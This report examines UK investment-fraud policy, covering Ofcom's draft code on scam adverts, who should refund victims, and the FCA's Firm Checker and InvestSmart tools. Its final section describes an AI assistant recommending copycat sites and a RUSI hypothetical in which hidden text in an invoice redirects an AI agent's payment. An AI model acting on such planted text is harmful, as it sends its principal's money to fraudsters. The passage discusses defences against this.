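Under the Online Safety Act, platforms have had duties since March 2025 over illegal content that users post, including fraud, and Ofcom can fine platforms that fail to meet them. The Act's separate duties on fraudulent paid-for adverts will not apply before 2027.

If a scammer posts a deepfake of Martin Lewis from an ordinary account, the platform already has a legal duty to deal with it. The platform has no such duty yet if the scammer runs the same video as a paid advert, even though it then earns money from the scam. Viewers may not notice any difference. When Ofcom showed people six examples and asked which were paid-for adverts, only 3% got them all right.

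Once in force, the advertising duties will require the largest social media and search services to use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, minimise how long the adverts stay up, and remove them swiftly once the services know about them. An advert counts as fraudulent if it amounts to one of a list of offences, which includes financial services offences as well as fraud itself. Unauthorised promotions like those in the FCA's review should therefore count even without proof that the seller meant to steal.

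The duties have been delayed. In May 2025 the fraud minister, Hanson (2025), told a fellow peer that Ofcom would consult on the code by early 2026, but it did not do so until 10 July. Ofcom told Reuters that factors beyond its control, particularly a legal challenge against the government, had affected the timetable. Rathi had accepted in 2025 that Ofcom would deal with child protection first. The consumer group Which?, however, complained of repeated delays in a letter to the government and asked ministers to tell Ofcom to deliver the codes as soon as possible.

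### Ofcom's draft code

The draft code contains nearly 40 measures. Ofcom wants platforms to check that people who open advertising accounts work for the business they name. Platforms would also have to check that anyone advertising banking or investments is legally allowed to, for example because the FCA has authorised them. They would have to ban advertisers who post scams and stop them from opening new accounts. Police and other trusted bodies would get a dedicated channel for reporting adverts.

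These proposals fit the FCA's findings well. Checking advertisers against the FCA's register should catch most unauthorised ones, except those that steal a real firm's identity, so the identity checks matter too. An effective ban would stop repeat offenders.

Ofcom wants platforms that offer advertisers AI tools for generating adverts to test whether criminals could use those tools to make scams. It argues that generative AI has made fraudulent adverts much cheaper and easier to produce. One safety technology firm told Ofcom that the cost of cloning a voice fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. Rathi's speeches leave out this argument about cost. But testing a platform's own tools won't stop a criminal who makes the video elsewhere. Checks on the advertiser are more promising, because they work equally well however convincing the video is.

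Ofcom said that no major platform already had all of its proposed measures in place, and admitted that the package could be expensive. On some platforms, a chain of intermediaries sells the advertising space by automatic auction, so the platform may not know who the advertiser is and cannot easily check them. This is a fair objection for those platforms, but not for Meta when an advertiser registers with it directly, as the Reuters reporter did.

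Rathi's remark that platforms don't need guidance is hard to reconcile with a code of nearly 40 measures. He is probably right that they could take many of these measures already. But a code also gives Ofcom a standard to judge them by, and companies that break the duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater, which for a company of Meta's size is the 10%.

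The government backed the proposals on 1 December 2026. Lucy Rigby, the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, said they would help prevent social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise", according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Home Office also supports them. Political support makes the code more likely to survive, but Parliament must still approve it after Ofcom publishes its final decisions, which Ofcom plans to do by mid-2027 at the latest. Ofcom left the details of automatic scam detection to a separate consultation.

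### Who should bear the losses

A fine would punish a platform but would not refund victims. Under the current rules, the sending and receiving banks split the refund for a fraudulent transfer equally, and the platform that showed the advert pays nothing. If a victim loses £10,000 and the rules cover all of it, each bank pays £5,000.

Rathi thinks the banks have a point when they object to this. He told the committee in June 2025 that successive governments had decided against making technology firms share the cost, which he called a political judgement. In March 2026 he went a little further and argued that "financial liability does make a difference". He told the Treasury Committee that victims had got back 88% of the money they lost to scams covered by the refund rules, about £173 million. Smart added that the number of cases fell by 15% in the first year.

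The fall is encouraging, but other things may have contributed to it, and criminals can move to payments that the rules don't cover. Tennant reported that investment scam losses still rose by 40% in 2025. Cavaglieri warns in *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms* that many victims of scams on social media do not qualify for refunds.

Taking care offers people little protection against a good fake. This weakens the argument that victims should bear some of the loss because people are more careful when their own money is at stake. When Ofcom showed people a fake advert featuring a public figure who has repeatedly said that they don't do adverts, 23% thought it was genuine and another 18% were unsure. Victims also can't change how a platform vets its advertisers, however careful they become.

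Banks can delay or question a payment, and the refund rules give them a reason to do it well. But platforms can remove scam adverts, which banks can't, so making platforms pay part of the refund would put some of the cost on the company best placed to prevent the scam. It would also change the incentive Ofcom describes, since a scam advert could cost the platform more than the platform earned from it.

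The main difficulty is proving that a scam began with an advert on a particular platform. In Ofcom's research, 21% of people who had engaged with a fraudulent advert took between a few days and more than a month to realise it was a scam. By then the advert may have gone, and the victim may not remember which platform it was on. A platform might reasonably refuse to pay for a scam that began with an email. If platforms had to pay whenever a customer blamed them, they might turn away small, honest advertisers to be safe.

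These objections are much weaker when the FCA has already flagged the advertiser. In that case the platform had a warning and took the money anyway, and it should be able to tell from its own records which adverts it ran and when. A government that didn't want to make platforms liable for every scam could start with adverts from flagged advertisers.

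## What the FCA tells consumers, and how far checking protects them

In May 2026, Rathi called consumers the "first true line of defence", meaning that they can check before they invest and question anything that seems too good to be true. He said this requires proper tools, such as the FCA's Firm Checker and InvestSmart campaign, and a trustworthy financial system, which for him means letting in only the right firms.

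Rathi was comparing consumers with the financial industry when he said "first". The word isn't literally true of a scam that starts with an advert, because the platform could have stopped it earlier. How much consumers can do depends on what checks can catch and whether people make them.

### How Firm Checker works

Firm Checker is a free search tool on the FCA's website. A law firm's note, Spencer West's *FCA launches Firm Checker* (2025), describes it as a response to old complaints that the public found the FCA's full register hard to use. The FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016), which the regulator has since updated, sets out four steps:

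1. Search for the firm by name.
2. Select the product or service it is offering.
3. Check that the firm has authorisation, and permission for that product or service.
4. Check that the contact details the firm gave match the ones listed.

A green or red bar shows the firm's status. Permission matters as well as authorisation, because an authorised firm may be allowed to sell insurance but not investments. Some firms are only registered with the FCA, which is a weaker status than authorisation. Their customers are unlikely to be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or to get compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm fails, according to the FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023).

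Firm Checker should work well against schemes like Quantum AI. It is mainly a list of firms that have permission, so a newly invented name won't come up as authorised, whereas scammers can get round a list of known scams by changing their name or web address. The quality of the deepfake makes no difference either, because someone who looks up the firm doesn't have to decide whether Martin Lewis's face is real.

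### What a check can miss

A clone firm is a fraudster posing as an authorised firm. The fraudster may copy the firm's name, address and FCA reference number, or even send the victim to the firm's genuine website, while giving out a different phone number or email address. For example, if a caller claims to work for a well-known wealth manager, the victim may look it up, see a green bar and find that it has permission to sell investments. All of this is true of the real firm. Only the fourth step can expose the caller, and a victim who stops at the green bar may trust the caller more than before checking.

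The FCA warns that fraudsters may also try to get around the fourth step by claiming that the listed contact details are out of date. It says this is unlikely to be true because it updates the tool every 24 hours on average. But firms supply their own details, and most have to update or confirm them only once a year, so a genuine number could be months out of date. The FCA does not guarantee the accuracy of what firms send it. It advises customers to ring the FCA in these cases, which is sensible but means making another call while someone is pressing them to invest.

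Comparing a caller's number with the one listed on Firm Checker is also less safe than calling the listed number. Many of the callers in the Which? investigation had spoofed their numbers, and a fraudster could presumably make the real firm's number appear on the victim's screen, where it would match the listing. A customer who hangs up and dials the listed number should reach the real firm. In November 2026 the FCA advised consumers to use the contact details on Firm Checker, according to Actuarial Post. Customers should also find the tool themselves, because fraudsters can make fake copies of it.

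A green bar also doesn't prove that a firm is honest. Rathi said in May that the FCA and its partners were finding more cases of serious organised crime abusing FCA-registered firms. Firm Checker leaves out a firm's past fines and any published restrictions on its crypto business, which are on the full register. An authorised firm can also sell unregulated products, over which the FCA has more limited powers.

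Some AI-enabled fraud doesn't involve a firm that the victim could look up. Firm Checker can't help a parent who hears a cloned voice begging for money, or someone whose voice a criminal has cloned to set up a direct debit.

And the check only helps people who act on the result. The KnightPips victim let her contact explain it away.

The FCA has said people who use Firm Checker "can significantly reduce their chances of falling victim to fraud", according to AML Intelligence. This is plausible for scams by unauthorised firms, which include most of those described so far. The effect would be hard to measure, because people who look up a firm are probably more careful to begin with and might lose less money than others even if the tool did nothing.

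### Why confidence is not skill

The FCA (2026) published a survey on 26 November in which 33% of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. The release, as printed in Actuarial Post, gives neither the sample size nor the survey dates, so small differences between groups may mean little. The 33% also reflects only what people suspected, so some of those promotions may have involved no AI, and anyone who was fooled by a perfect deepfake would have answered no.

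| Answer | All adults | Under-35s | Over-65s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they have seen an AI-made investment promotion in the past year | 33% | 56% | – |
| Think they could identify an AI investment scam | 62% | 74% | – |
| Think they could tell whether AI had made or altered a recording of a well-known person | 49% | – | – |
| Would check for FCA authorisation before investing | – | 38% | 73% |

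People were less confident when the question was about a well-known person. This is consistent with their other answers, since someone fooled by the person's face might still be wary of a guaranteed return.

The large gap is between the age groups. Under-35s are confident they can spot fakes, but they are only about half as likely as over-65s to say they would look for authorisation. They may be better at spotting fakes because they have seen more of them. The survey can't show whether this is true, because people were asked about their ability but not tested on it. A proper test would show people a mixture of real and fake recordings and count both the fakes they caught and the real ones they rejected, since someone who called everything fake would catch every scam without any skill. Everyday life gives people poor feedback on their ability because they remember the clumsy fakes they noticed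 and never find out about many of the good ones.

The closest comparison is Ofcom's experiment with a fake celebrity advert. The 59% who were neither fooled nor unsure presumably recognised the fake. That is more than the 49% who told the FCA they could judge a recording, so adults as a whole may not be badly overconfident about spotting fakes of celebrities. But the person in Ofcom's advert was known for refusing to do adverts, so people could recognise the fake without spotting a flaw in it. The totals also don't show whether the confident people were the ones who got it right.

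American research has compared each investor's confidence with their knowledge, although it did not test whether they could spot AI fakes. *Overconfident investors are more likely to fall for scams, FINRA study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study for the investor education foundation of FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The study used a 2024 survey of 2,861 investors, who rated their own investment knowledge from one to seven and then took a 12-question quiz. A quarter of them counted as overconfident, meaning they rated themselves above average but scored below average.

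Of these overconfident investors, 8% said they had lost money to an investment scam, compared with 1% to 3% in the other groups. Since 3.4% of the whole sample had lost money, the overconfident quarter must account for more than half of the victims. The link held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, gender, race and ethnicity. But overconfidence may not cause the losses, because these investors are also more interested in risky products and so may come across more scams.

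The study gives reason to doubt that checking is enough. Overconfident investors were more likely than others to say they had looked up their adviser on BrokerCheck, FINRA's checking tool, and half of them worried about fraud, compared with 37% of the sample. People may start worrying and checking after they have lost money, or they may check their adviser but not a stranger who messages them about a crypto coin.

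Knowledge was a weak defence too. The researchers described an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year, a classic sign of fraud. Even without any use of AI, 58% of the overconfident investors said they would put money in and, more worryingly, so did 45% of the group the researchers called competent.

Victims can stay confident well after they have paid. When the FBI warned people that they were victims of an investment scam, nearly eight in ten had no idea, according to Money Talks News' *Nearly 8 Out of 10 People Warned by the FBI* (2026). They were pleased with gains that existed only on a screen. A check is therefore most useful before the first payment, while the customer still has doubts.

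### Training people to resist hype

People use Firm Checker to look up a firm, while InvestSmart, the FCA's other example of a tool, is meant to change how they make investment decisions. LBC's *FCA launches tool to help investors recognise signs of investment hype* describes InvestSmart's questionnaire, the Hype Type Revealer, which shows how far someone is a "calm", "informed" or "rational" investor and then directs them to training with investment tasks. A calm investor, as the term is used here, doesn't give in to urgency.

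The FCA reported in October 2026 that the training cut high-risk investment decisions by 34.9% in initial testing, and that the reduction was still evident after seven days, according to AiSeek's *FCA survey* (2026), a summary of the FCA's release. A week-long effect is encouraging because the pressure in an investment scam often lasts for days. But the summary gives no sample size, comparison group or starting rate, so a fall of 34.9% could mean that risky choices went from 60% to 39% or from 6% to about 4%.

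High-risk investments aren't necessarily scams, either, and many authorised firms sell them legally. Training that made people avoid all risky investments would protect them from some fraud, but it would also put them off genuine ones, and the FCA has been trying to get more people to invest. It would be better if people rejected more scams while accepting as many honest offers as before, but the 34.9% figure doesn't show whether they did.

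Consumers could certainly get better at spotting warning signs. For the same release, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 9 October, all of whom owned investments or might buy some within a year. Faced with a "last chance to buy", 37% said they might feel pressure to hurry, while 36% said they would become more cautious. Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026) also reports the 36% figure. Only 5% said a graph of a rising price would make them suspicious of the pressure it creates. This is a serious weakness because fake trading sites show victims such a rise before asking for more money.

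### Whether warnings shift the burden to victims

One objection to this advice is that it leaves the checking to the person who knows least about the scam, and afterwards makes the loss look like the victim's fault for not checking. A warning is also cheaper for a regulator than a prosecution, and it costs the platform that sold the advert nothing.

Rathi came closest to answering this in November 2025, in the first of two speeches on financial capability, which is the knowledge, confidence and support people need to make good financial decisions. (Rathi (2026) gave the second, *Financial capability in a digital age*, on 30 November this year.) In the first, he acknowledged that responsibility and risk are increasingly shifting to individuals while the right support hasn't kept up. He blamed several weak spots, including people's lack of confidence in identifying scams, on a lack of support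 and tools, and said they "aren't necessarily failures of personal responsibility or intelligence".

He also gave figures that show who would suffer if the FCA relied too much on consumers. One in ten adults was not confident of identifying a scam. The share was 16% in households with an income below £15,000 and 17% among people over 75. Poorer households may be unable to absorb a loss to fraud. Older people's lack of confidence may be useful, though, if it is why so many over-65s say they would check.

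In May 2026 Rathi added that the fight against financial crime is "not regulators versus industry versus consumer", because all of them face the same criminals. They do, but that doesn't settle who should do the work of stopping them or who should pay when it fails, so a bank and its customer can still disagree about a refund.

Rathi's better answer is that he also wants banks to spend more and platforms to keep scam adverts off their services, so consumers aren't left to protect themselves alone. Checking a firm takes a few minutes and can save someone £25,000, so the FCA should recommend it. The objection would be much stronger if a missed check became a reason to refuse refunds, or if the government treated Firm Checker as a substitute for the duties on platforms, but Rathi has proposed neither.

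### When an AI does the checking

All of this advice assumes that the fraudster has to deceive a person. RUSI's commentary of 2 December 2026 argues that fraudsters increasingly need to deceive only the AI that the person relies on. Its real example is the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, whose website closed after the company went into administration in January. Fraudsters set up copycat sites, and by June ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers, according to the scam-checking service Ask Silver.

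The same thing could happen with investments. FCA research reported in International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* found that among 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are considering it, 56% trust AI tools, more than trust the traditional press, and 38% would make an investment decision on an AI's output alone. It also found that 44% wrongly believe that financial information from AI is regulated, though 86% said they understood the need to check the sources an AI cites. The FCA has been considering whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under regulatory oversight, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

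An agent that can make payments is riskier than one that only makes recommendations, because the customer may never see the website or invoice that misled it. In RUSI's hypothetical case, hidden text in an invoice redirects a business's payment. The business owner never reads the invoice, so advice to be more sceptical would not help, but limiting the agent's authority would. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose whom to pay. If the bank or the software enforced the narrower permission, the agent could not send money to the fraudster's new account.

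AI agents might also be better than people at routine checks. An agent could look up every firm on the FCA's register and compare every contact detail, without skipping a step because a friendly caller was in a hurry. But it would have to take the firm's details from the FCA rather than from the website it was checking, because clone firms rely on people trusting the details they supply.
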